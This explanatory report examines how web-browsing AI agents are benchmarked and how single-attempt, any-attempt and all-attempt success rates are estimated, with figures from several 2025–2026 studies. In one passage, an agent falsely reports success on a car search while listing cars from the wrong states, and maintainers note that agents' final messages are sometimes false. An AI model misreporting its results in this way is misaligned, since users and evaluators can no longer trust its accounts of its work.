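# Single-attempt and any-attempt success in web-browsing agents: unreliability or missing capability?

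## What is a browser agent tested on, and what counts as success?

A browser agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and reading pages. A user might ask one to find a flight that lands before nine in the evening, or to list the used cars on a dealer's site that fit a budget. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, is a well-known example. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent has completed each one. The usual headline score, called pass@1, is the share of tasks an agent completes when it gets one attempt at each. An attempt is a complete, independent try from a fresh start. When the agent gets several attempts at each task, the share it completes at least once, called pass@any, is often much higher.

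### The loop, the model and the scaffold

A browser agent works in a loop, and *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version. At each step the model receives the user's instruction, a screenshot of the page, the page's address and title, and a record of its last ten actions. It writes a short line of reasoning and then one action. Actions include clicking at a point on the screen, typing, pressing a key, scrolling, dragging, going back, switching tabs and waiting. Software carries out the action in a real browser and takes a new screenshot, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the agent decides to stop or reaches a step limit, which is 100 in *MolmoWeb*. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing fails the task.

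The scaffold is everything in this system other than the model: the prompts, the tools, the view of the page, the memory, the step limit and the rules for retrying. Scaffolds differ a good deal. Some give the model the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page in which every button and link has a number. The model can then select an element by its number instead of by its position in an image.

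These choices affect scores. When Gupta and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark with an accessibility-tree scaffold, it completed 34.8% of tasks with a limit of 30 steps and 44.8% with a limit of 100. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project hosted at Princeton University, covers 12 models on the same benchmark under two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use. On the project's *Online Mind2Web* results page, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 42.3% of tasks under SeeAct and 32.0% under Browser-Use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a high reasoning budget, did better under Browser-Use, completing 39.3% of tasks compared with 30.3% under SeeAct. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for a few points of either difference. Still, neither scaffold is better for every model, and a benchmark score reflects the model and the scaffold together.

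### One task, from instruction to verdict

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. One task asks for used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on KBB, an American car-pricing site, with the highest price first. The agent starts on KBB, and its prompt includes an instruction not to use Google Search, because Xue and colleagues wanted to test how well agents navigate a site. The agent has to reach the used-car listings, choose the make, set both ends of the year range and change the sort order.

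Operator failed this task because it set the years to 2001–2012 instead of 2004–2012. Its filter would include every car the user wanted, along with some older ones, but the benchmark gives no partial credit. Xue and colleagues also wrote instructions for an automatic judge, which list this same mismatch as an example of failure. A filter on price, years or number of bedrooms has to match the request exactly.

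On another task, which asked for men's black blazers in size M on Uniqlo's site, Operator clicked on blue by mistake, then rechecked the page and changed the colour to black. The mistake was about as small as the one on KBB, but it did no harm because Operator caught it. Many attempts succeed or fail on such details. In Xue and colleagues' analysis, wrong or missing filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors.

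### Why Xue and colleagues built a new benchmark

Before Online-Mind2Web, developers of browser agents mostly reported scores on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. By early 2025, several claimed success rates close to 90%. Xue and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy, partly because a language model had generated many of them. To check, they built a simple agent that wrote one Google query, opened a result and looked for the answer there, doing nothing else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

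A later audit, *Emergence WebVoyager* by Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), supports the same conclusion. They reviewed all 643 WebVoyager tasks and judged that about 15% barely require a browser. One asks for the men's 100-metre world record, which a model has probably memorised. They wrote a stricter version with 535 tasks, on which Operator succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. The task sets differ, so the drop reflects harder and clearer tasks as well as any leniency in the original scoring.

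Xue and colleagues started their own benchmark from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks that crowdworkers wrote for real websites. They sampled 650 tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They discarded tasks that were vaguely worded, that the websites no longer supported, or that were on sites with strong protection against bots. The final benchmark has 300 tasks: 167 original Mind2Web tasks, 24 that the team rewrote, 34 from the related benchmark Mind2Web-Live, and 75 new ones on popular sites.

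A task counts as easy if a human annotator needed up to five steps (83 tasks), medium if they needed six to ten (143), and hard if they needed eleven or more (74). Tasks that take a person more steps need not be harder for a machine, but agents did do worse on them. Across the six agents that Xue and colleagues tested, average success fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. The crude search agent solved 22% of a sample of the new tasks, including about half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones. On the full set, Operator reached 61.3%, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 reached 56.3%, and the other four agents scored between 28% and 31%. Stronger agents have since outperformed all six.

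### Live websites and private copies

Researchers can also avoid the live web. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working versions of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing a shop's content. They filled these with data from real sites and added tools such as a map. Because the researchers control the databases, a program can check the outcome directly, such as by looking up whether an order exists. A script returns the sites to a fixed starting state, so two attempts at a task can start from exactly the same pages. If one succeeds and the other fails, a difference in the website is unlikely to be the reason.

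Mock sites offer less variety than the real web. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, count only five websites across WebArena's 812 tasks, compared with 136 for Online-Mind2Web. Akkil and colleagues add that mock sites often lack the elaborate date pickers, endlessly scrolling lists and pop-up banners found on real ones. An agent that does well on a copy of a shop could therefore get stuck on an actual one.

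Live websites supply that realism, but they change without warning. In *WebCanvas* (2024), Pan, Kong and colleagues rechecked 780 Mind2Web tasks and found that 96, or 12%, had expired. *WebForge* (2026) says this happened within one year. The *Online-Mind2Web* dataset page lists 36 tasks replaced on 3 November 2025 because they had stopped working or sat behind CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and ten more replaced by 2 January 2026. The maintainers try to keep each replacement on the same website and at a similar length, but an agent tested in spring 2025 and one tested in 2026 still faced somewhat different tasks.

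More than 75 WebVoyager tasks mention fixed dates, many of them now past, so a request for a hotel in January 2024, for example, is impossible as written. Testers move the dates forward, but Akkil and colleagues found that many do not explain how. The choice of date matters because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month, so later dates take more clicks.

A live task can differ between attempts, even on the same day. Sites change their layout with the visitor's location. For example, ESPN may drop ice hockey from its front page in some countries, and European visitors get cookie banners. A site may also block one attempt with a CAPTCHA but not the next. *TimeWarp* (2026), which argues for testing on controlled copies, predicts that such defences will become stricter. Gupta and colleagues rented browsers from a service that can solve some CAPTCHAs, and allowed up to ten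 retries when the browsing environment failed. If a task still did not run, they counted it as a failure. Some recorded failures on live benchmarks therefore have little to do with the agent's ability.

### Who decides, and on how many attempts

In every benchmark, a person, script or model judges whether each attempt succeeded. WebArena can rely largely on scripts, but Online-Mind2Web can't, because outsiders can't inspect KBB's servers and the right answer changes as cars sell. In Xue and colleagues' study, at least two people judged each attempt from the instruction, the list of actions and the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The team also built WebJudge, which uses a language model to judge attempts and agrees with human verdicts about 85% of the time.

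OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic evaluation. It tells developers to exclude the agent's final message from the evidence, since these messages are sometimes false. In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It reported success, but the cars it listed were in Wisconsin and California.

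Most published scores rest on one attempt per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe this as standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards, even though the name pass@1 suggests an estimate of a probability. Each of the 22 entries on the Princeton project's Online-Mind2Web page comes from a single run. The project has since stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, average three to five runs.

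Cost is probably part of the reason. OSU NLP has outsourced its human evaluation to Careerflow, which charges $3,500 for a full set of 300 attempts, one per task, and $10 for each further attempt, according to its *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* page. At those rates, judging five attempts per task would cost $15,500. Running the agent adds to this. The Princeton project recorded a cost of $1,577 for a single pass with Claude Sonnet 4 under Browser-Use, although its maintainers warned in October 2026 that some of their cost figures are twice the true amount.

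A single run gives a fair estimate of an agent's average score but a poor one of how it handles any particular task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

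*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents operating a whole desktop computer may also fail a task they have completed before, even with the same model and instruction. Suppose an agent sets KBB's year filter to 2001 today and fails, then sets it to 2004 tomorrow and succeeds. A benchmark that tests it once will record a failure or a success depending on the day, so a single result may not show whether the agent can do the task.

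## How are single-attempt and any-attempt success calculated?

An agent's per-task success rate, p, is the probability that it completes a given task on one attempt. Both pass@1 and pass@any depend on p. If an agent attempted the KBB car search a thousand times and set the filters correctly on 400 of them, its p for that search would be about 40%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats p as a fixed but unknown number, even though the outcome varies from attempt to attempt. Because p depends on the agent and the judge as well as the task, a new scaffold or a stricter judge can change p for the same car search.

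### From one task to a benchmark score

Pass@1 is the mean of p over all the tasks in a benchmark. An agent fails one attempt with probability 1 − p, and fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. It therefore succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the mean of this probability over the tasks. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the mean of p^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If p is 40% on the car search, five attempts will include at least one success 92% of the time, and all five will succeed 1% of the time.

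Pass@k has to be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the other half has a pass@5 of 50%, because extra attempts change nothing. Putting its average success rate of 50% into the formula would wrongly give 97%.

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python functions. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100 samples. Programmers often have unit tests, short programs that check whether code works, so they can generate many samples and keep one that passes. Web tasks rarely come with such a test, and by the time an attempt fails, the agent may already have ordered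 the wrong item.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* to measure reliability in work like customer service. Their benchmark has agents handle retail and airline requests from a simulated customer, and pass^k is the chance that an agent handles the same request correctly on all k attempts. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed a sizeable group of tasks almost every time and been much less dependable on others.

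### Estimating the scores from a few attempts

Nobody can observe p directly. Testers run n attempts at each task, count the c successes, and estimate the scores from those counts.

| Measure | True value for one task | Estimate from c successes in n attempts |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | p | c / n |
| pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) |
| pass^k | p^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k) |

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. Suppose an agent completes a task on two of five attempts. The five attempts form ten pairs. Three of the pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 70%. One pair contains two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 10%. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

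These estimates are unbiased, meaning they would average out to the true value if testers repeated the whole evaluation many times. Chen and colleagues proved this for pass@k, which they estimated for k up to 100 using 200 samples per problem. Gupta and colleagues applied the same formula to browser agents, with five attempts per task and k from 1 to 4.

A tester could also run exactly k attempts and check whether any succeeded. This is right on average too, but it is noisy because each task scores either 0% or 100%. On a task with p of 20%, the true pass@5 is 67%. Milletarì and Kundu's exact variance formula gives a standard deviation of 47 percentage points for an estimate from five attempts and 19 points for one from 20 attempts. This noise is a good reason to be careful with the result for any single task, though averaging over hundreds of tasks greatly reduces it.

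A common shortcut for pass^k is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, giving (c/n)^k. *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, Schmid's explainer for developers, presents this formula. It would be correct if c/n were exactly the true success rate p, but with few attempts it is too high on average. Suppose p is 50% and a tester runs two attempts. The true pass^2 is 25%. The shortcut gives 25% if the agent succeeds once (half the time), 100% if it succeeds twice (a quarter of the time), and 0% if it fails both times (a quarter of the time). The average is 37.5%, which is 1.5 times the true value.

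The error arises because the shortcut in effect draws k attempts from the n with replacement, so it can count the same success more than once. Milletarì and Kundu also attribute it to the upward curve of p^k, which means a lucky set of attempts raises the estimate by more than an unlucky set lowers it. With five attempts and k = 5, the shortcut averages 11% for a task whose true pass^5 is 3%. The matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives estimates that are too low. Chen and colleagues found that they are still somewhat low when n is more than five times k.

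### Two agents with the same pass@1

In a hypothetical example, two agents, A and B, each attempt the same ten tasks five times. Agent A completes five of the tasks every time and never completes the other five. Agent B completes five of the tasks twice each and the other five three times each. Each agent succeeds on 25 of its 50 attempts, so both have a pass@1 of 50%.

| Number of attempts, k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
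|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, pass@k | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent A, pass^k | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B, pass@k | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent B, pass^k | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

B's pass@2 of 80% is the average of 70% on tasks with two successes and 90% on tasks with three, both calculated with the counting rule above. A user could rely on A for half the tasks but should not give it the others. B might complete any of the ten tasks, but a user could not rely on it for any of them. A leaderboard that reports only pass@1 would show the two agents as equal.

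Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use the same counts to separate tasks an agent completes in every run from those it completes in only some. All of B's tasks and none of A's are in the second group. That group produces the entire gap between pass@k and pass@1, because each task adds (1 − p) − (1 − p)^k to the gap, which is zero when p is 0 or 1. With five attempts, the most a task can add is 53 points, when its p is about one third. With 20 attempts, the most is 81 points, when p is about 15%. As testers collect more attempts, the gap therefore depends more on tasks the agent rarely completes.

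Real agents can differ much as A and B do. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 tasks in simulated banks. On the 25 tasks that involve a conversation with a simulated colleague, Grok 4.7 succeeded on 36.5% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol on 42.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Grok completed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, but none all eight times. Sol completed only 14 at least once, but five of those all eight times.

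### Why pass@any needs the number of attempts

Pass@any counts every attempt a tester happens to have collected. Another attempt can add a task to those completed at least once but can never remove one, so the score tends to rise with the number of attempts even if the agent stays the same.

Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, uses dice to show how the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If rolling a six counts as a success, an ordinary die has a pass@3 of 42% and a pass@10 of 84%. A 20-sided die that must land on one particular face has a pass@100 of 99.4%. An agent with the same 5% success rate on every task would have a pass@any of 23% after five attempts and 64% after 20. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether a pass@any of 64% comes from a fairly good agent with two tries or a poor one with 20.

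Gaps between single-attempt and any-attempt success are also comparable only at the same k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.7%, a pass@20 of 89.4% and a pass^20 of 10.9%. Its gap of almost 38 points at k = 20 is not comparable to a gap measured with five attempts. When two evaluations collected different numbers of attempts, the unbiased formula can estimate both gaps at the same k, as long as k is no larger than the smaller number.

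Using five attempts to predict pass@20 requires an assumption about how p varies between tasks. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which p is greater than zero, however small p is. Even that limit describes only the current agent, because pass@k neither predicts nor bounds performance after further training, as Milletarì and Kundu note.

### How little a row of failures proves

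An agent that fails a task five times out of five scores zero on it by every measure, but five failures don't show that p is zero or close to it. If p were 45%, the agent would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.55^5 is roughly 0.05. At 95% confidence, five failures therefore rule out only values of p above about 45%.

| Failures in a row | Highest p still compatible, at 95% confidence |
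|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for reasonably large n. Strong evidence of a low success rate is therefore expensive. At Careerflow's prices for Online-Mind2Web, judging 59 attempts at each of the 300 tasks would cost $177,500, not including the cost of running the agent.

Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a p as low as 55%, so even agent A could be less consistent than its results suggest. One success in five attempts is even weaker evidence, because it is compatible with a p as low as about 1%.

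Milletarì and Kundu point out that when a tester observes zero successes, the standard variance formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester knew p exactly. This can affect many tasks in a large benchmark. If an agent has a p of 20% on each of 100 tasks, it will fail all five attempts on about 33 of them, and pass@any will count those as tasks it never completes.

Some statisticians deal with this by starting from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for p, and updating it with the results. If every value of p is equally plausible at the start, five failures give an estimate of one in seven instead of zero. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few trials, and replace it with estimates of this kind, each with an interval around it. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples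 with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, also use results from the other tasks in a benchmark to inform the estimate for each task. Both approaches give more sensible estimates than zero, but with so few attempts, the estimate for a single task depends heavily on the prior.

### When attempts are not independent

Every formula so far assumes that attempts at a task are independent and share the same p. Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next, and that nothing outside the agent makes attempts succeed or fail together. Rupawalla notes that without this condition, pass^k still describes the attempts that took place, but it isn't the probability that k new attempts would all succeed. Browser agents can violate the assumption in several ways.

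Sharing an account is one way that attempts can affect each other. Suppose an agent puts a blazer in its basket on Uniqlo's site during the first attempt, and the second attempt uses the same login. The second attempt may end with two blazers in the basket, or the agent may find the right one already there. Li and colleagues therefore give each attempt its own isolated session and warn that shared database rows, cached data or side effects make pass@k unreliable. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses self-hosted websites partly to avoid account histories and leftover data.

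Benchmarks differ in how well they document what they reset between attempts. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviews several of them. τ-bench resets its database between runs, whereas the documentation for a benchmark that uses virtual machines doesn't fully describe what it restores.

Website defences can also make the result of one attempt depend on earlier attempts. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that bot checks on live sites became more frequent as they sent more requests from one address. They ran at most one attempt on a site at a time and waited two minutes before starting the next. They also removed nine websites that blocked their network on at least half of the attempts. After these and other exclusions, 280 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks remained. Akkil and colleagues write that testers have no standard way to count the failures that such blocks cause.

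The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose an agent completes a task whenever it can access the website, but the website blocks the agent's address all day on half of all days. Five attempts on one day will either all succeed or all fail. Pass@1 and pass@5 are therefore both 50%, whereas five independent attempts with a p of 50% would give a pass@5 of 97%. Five failures on a blocked day also provide no more evidence than one, so the limits in the table above do not apply.

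Memory between attempts usually raises pass@any instead. Suppose a filter is in one of two menus, and the agent has time to try only one per attempt. An agent that guesses independently each time will find the filter within two attempts 75% of the time, while one that remembers its first guess will always find it by the second. That may be a useful ability, but the score then measures how well the agent learns from its failures rather than estimating pass@2 for separate attempts.

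Defining an attempt involves choices. Because Gupta and colleagues retry after environment failures, one of their recorded attempts may contain several starts. Retrying prevents some technical faults from counting against the agent and moves the measured p closer to what the agent would achieve on a site that always works. Testers can make attempts more independent by clearing the agent's memory, using a new account each time and spreading attempts over several days. On a live website, though, longer intervals also give the pages more time to change.

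### Putting an interval on the gap

If an agent attempts each of a benchmark's 300 tasks five times, the 1,500 results aren't independent evidence of how it handles web tasks in general. Five attempts at the car search, for example, mostly show how the agent does on that one task.

Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty. The first is that tasks differ in difficulty, and another set of tasks would have produced another average. The second is that the agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. With M tasks and n attempts at each, the variance of the estimated pass@1 is

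(variance of p between tasks + mean of p(1 − p) / n) / M.

Running more attempts per task reduces only the second term inside the brackets, while adding tasks reduces both. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained an average score of 48%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points with this formula and 2.5 points when they treated all 400 results as independent. A tester who wrongly assumed independence would report a range of about 5 points either side of the score instead of about 14.

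Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeating tasks reduces the variance if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts per task instead of one reduce it by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. A tester who only wants to measure pass@1 is therefore better off adding new tasks than repeating old ones. Measuring the gap still requires repetition, since a single attempt at each task gives no information about it.

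The answer also depends on whether the tester wants to know how an agent performs on only the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web or on web tasks in general. For the 300 tasks alone, differences between tasks are not a source of error, and enough attempts can make the estimate as precise as needed. For web tasks in general, the tester has to include the first term and assume that the 300 tasks resemble a random sample, since more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative set.

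A tester can calculate a confidence interval for the gap between single-attempt and any-attempt success from the differences on individual tasks. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which uses the difference on each question instead of the two overall scores. The formula works equally well for two measures of one agent. For each task, the tester subtracts c/n from the estimate of pass@k. The mean of these differences is the gap. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean.

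Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of 300 tasks. It completes 120 tasks every time, 90 twice and 90 never. Pass@1 is 52% and pass@5 is 70%, so the gap is 18 points. For each task, the difference between the two scores is 60 points if the results were mixed and zero otherwise, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval from about 15 to 21. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of tasks would give an interval more than twice as wide, from 11 to 25.

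Rupawalla uses resampling, which also works for the gap and doesn't require a formula. A computer randomly draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, with repeats allowed. It keeps all the attempts at each chosen task together, recalculates the score, and repeats the process 20,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 42.5% on 25 banking tasks, the interval ran from 25.5% to 59.5%, even though the score came from 200 attempts. With so few tasks, any interval is rough, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that the 1.96 rule in particular can make a small evaluation look more precise than it is.

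Many Online-Mind2Web tasks share a website, so a confusing date picker or a block on one site can affect several tasks at once. Miller recommends treating such groups as clusters, and found that doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test. For browser agents, a tester could resample whole websites instead of single tasks, keeping every task and attempt from a site together.

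## How large are the gaps measured in browser agents?

In tests published in 2026, the gap between single-attempt and any-attempt success on web tasks ranges from about 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent, the tasks and the number of attempts.

### Repeated attempts on web tasks

Gupta and colleagues published one of the most complete sets of results, for MolmoWeb-8B, an open browser agent from the Allen Institute for AI with an 8-billion-parameter model. They ran it five times on each task, with up to 100 steps per attempt, and a language model judged the outcomes. On Online-Mind2Web, it completed 35.3% of tasks on a single attempt, 48.5% at least once in two attempts, 55.8% in three and 60.5% in four. On WebVoyager, which is easier, the figures were 78.2%, 89.0%, 92.8% and 94.7%.

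Extra attempts helped more than extra steps on WebVoyager. At least one of three attempts, each limited to 30 steps, succeeded on 86.2% of tasks, compared with 78.2% for a single attempt of up to 100 steps. A user would benefit only if something picked out the successful attempt, and Gupta and colleagues did this with the same judge that scored the attempts.

In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) gave their agent up to eight attempts per task. The agent, Weblica-8B, is a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL that they trained at Apple on copied and synthetic websites. With 30 steps per attempt, it completed 39.2% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in one attempt, 50.3% in two, 60.5% in four and 68.8% in eight. Without this training, the Qwen model completed 28.6% in one attempt and 54.4% in eight. Kar and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and the results for Weblica-8B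 varied by only one or two points. They object to retrying attempts that fail because of the environment, as Gupta and colleagues do, because it selectively discards some failures. Despite these differences, Weblica-8B has the same pass@4 as Gupta and colleagues' agent.

Results for stronger models are scarcer, and some come from companies with products to sell. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic describes a test by Browser Use, which makes the scaffold of that name and employs him as chief technology officer. The company ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 five times on 106 tasks with the same settings. Each run completed about 89 tasks, but the set of completed tasks was different each time. GPT-5.5 completed 64 tasks every time, 40 only some of the time and 2 never. Browser Use chose the tasks, built the judge and sells a service for running browser agents.

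nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), another vendor's test, covers 49 tasks on eight sites and gives its GPT and Claude agents six attempts at each. Scripts check the answers, so a language-model judge can't be the reason for mixed results. On 31 tasks from five of the sites, the GPT agent that works from screenshots completed 25 every time, 4 sometimes and 2 never. The corresponding Claude agent completed 23 every time, 6 sometimes and 2 never.

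Two other tests are less like everyday browsing. *ComponentBench* (2026) examines how agents handle individual parts of an interface. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between them. The score stayed the same because as many tasks went from pass to fail as from fail to pass. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair software they could also operate through its interface. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, made three attempts at each of 36 web-development tasks. It succeeded on 67.6% of attempts and completed 75.0% of the tasks at least once.

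| Agent | Tasks | Single attempt | At least once | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb-8B | Online-Mind2Web, 300 | 35.3% | 60.5% in 4 | 25.2 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | WebVoyager, 595 | 78.2% | 94.7% in 4 | 16.5 |
| Weblica-8B | Online-Mind2Web, 300 | 39.2% | 68.8% in 8 | 29.6 |
| Weblica-8B | WebTailBench (less common web tasks), 609 | 33.5% | 72.2% in 8 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Online-Mind2Web, 300 | 28.6% | 54.4% in 8 | 25.8 |
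| GPT-5.5 | Browser Use's own, 106 | about 84% | 98.1% in 5 | about 14 |
| GPT, from screenshots | WindTunnel, 31 | 89.2% | 93.5% in 6 | 4.3 |
| Claude, from screenshots | WindTunnel, 31 | 86.0% | 93.5% in 6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | ComponentBench, 278 | 52.5% | 61.2% in 2 | 8.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | CUA-SWE web development, 36 | 67.6% | 75.0% in 3 | 7.4 |

The WindTunnel percentages are calculated from the pass counts for each task, and the 61.2% for GPT-5 mini from the share of tasks whose outcome changed. *OpenWebRL* (2026) also reports a pass@4 above 90% on live websites for a trained agent with only 4 billion parameters.

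Comparing scores between rows is risky even when the benchmark is the same. Kar and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 28.6% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B on Online-Mind2Web, while *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 36.6% for the same model and benchmark. This eight-point difference is about as large as some of the gaps in the table. *RMSWeb* used a scaffold that supplied each page's code structure as well as screenshots, and it used GPT-4o as the judge.

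### Which failures do more attempts recover?

MolmoWeb-8B fails on 64.7% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in a single attempt. Allowing four attempts lowers the share of tasks it never completes by about 25 points, to about 40%. GPT-5.5 fails on about 16% of Browser Use's tasks in a single attempt, and allowing five attempts lowers that share by about 14 points, to 2%. Repeated attempts therefore recover roughly four in ten of MolmoWeb-8B's failures and nearly nine in ten of GPT-5.5's.

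If GPT-5.5 always completed the tasks it completed at least once in five attempts, it would complete almost all of Browser Use's tasks. On the 40 tasks with mixed results, it already succeeded on roughly 62% of attempts. MolmoWeb-8B, by contrast, would still fail on about 40% of the benchmark even if it always completed the tasks it managed at least once in four attempts. Making it more consistent would help a lot, but most of its missing score comes from tasks it failed on all four attempts.

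This comparison sets four attempts against five. Gupta and colleagues do not report pass@5, but their other figures narrow it down. If tasks are grouped by their number of successes in five attempts, no group can have a negative size. With that constraint, the four published averages imply that about 35% to 38% of tasks had no successes, about half had mixed results, and about a tenth had five successes.

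| Result of five attempts | MolmoWeb-8B on Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.5 on Browser Use's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed every time | about 11% | 60% |
| Completed sometimes | about 53% | 38% |
| Never completed | about 36% | 2% |

MolmoWeb-8B therefore has more tasks with mixed results than GPT-5.5, and many more that it never completes. It is less consistent by either measure. But the two agents were tested on different task sets, and some of the difference may come from Online-Mind2Web being harder.

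Some of the tasks MolmoWeb-8B never completes may also be impossible for any agent. Pham-Dinh and colleagues left 20 tasks out of Online-Mind2Web because they were outdated or because no agent could complete them from the team's network. They based each removal on the website or the task's wording, not on whether their own agents had solved the task. Websites might block another team's network differently, so the count of 20 doesn't transfer directly to MolmoWeb-8B, but it suggests that a few points of its 40-point shortfall could come from the benchmark.

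Strong models can also fail the same tasks repeatedly, so they aren't merely inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than MolmoWeb-8B, but when Wang and colleagues gave it three attempts at each of 36 software-repair tasks, it completed 22 every time, 5 sometimes and 9 never. Its single-attempt success rate was about 32 points short of 100%, and counting a success on any attempt recovered only about 7 of those points. Repairing software is harder than most browsing, though, and three attempts are few.

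Success after a failed attempt may also reflect luck more than skill. Kar and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on DeepShop, a benchmark of shopping tasks with several requirements each. It completed 3.3% of tasks on one attempt and 19.6% at least once in eight. A model with a 3.3% chance of success on every task would reach 23.5%, which is not much higher, so the model's rare successes were spread over many tasks. It completed 6.3% of tasks at least once in two attempts, almost double its single-attempt rate, which implies that two attempts at the same task almost never both succeeded. Its any-attempt score over eight attempts is about six times its single-attempt score, but few people would say that it can do the shopping tasks but does so inconsistently.

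### How MolmoWeb-8B's success rate varies between tasks

The curve published by Gupta and colleagues gives a rough idea of how MolmoWeb-8B's per-task success rate, p, is distributed, though they do not estimate this themselves. If p were 35.3% on every Online-Mind2Web task, pass@4 would be 1 − 0.647^4, or 82.5%. If p were always either 0 or 1, pass@4 would stay at 35.3%. The measured 60.5% is about midway between the two, so the tasks must differ widely in difficulty for this agent, but they can't all be tasks it either always or never completes.

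A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such variation. It is a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, with two parameters, α and β, that control its shape. If p follows a beta distribution, then

pass@k = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1) / (α + β + k − 1)].

Each bracket is the probability that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. Tasks the agent has already failed several times tend to be the hard ones, so the brackets get closer to 1 as k grows and each further attempt adds less.

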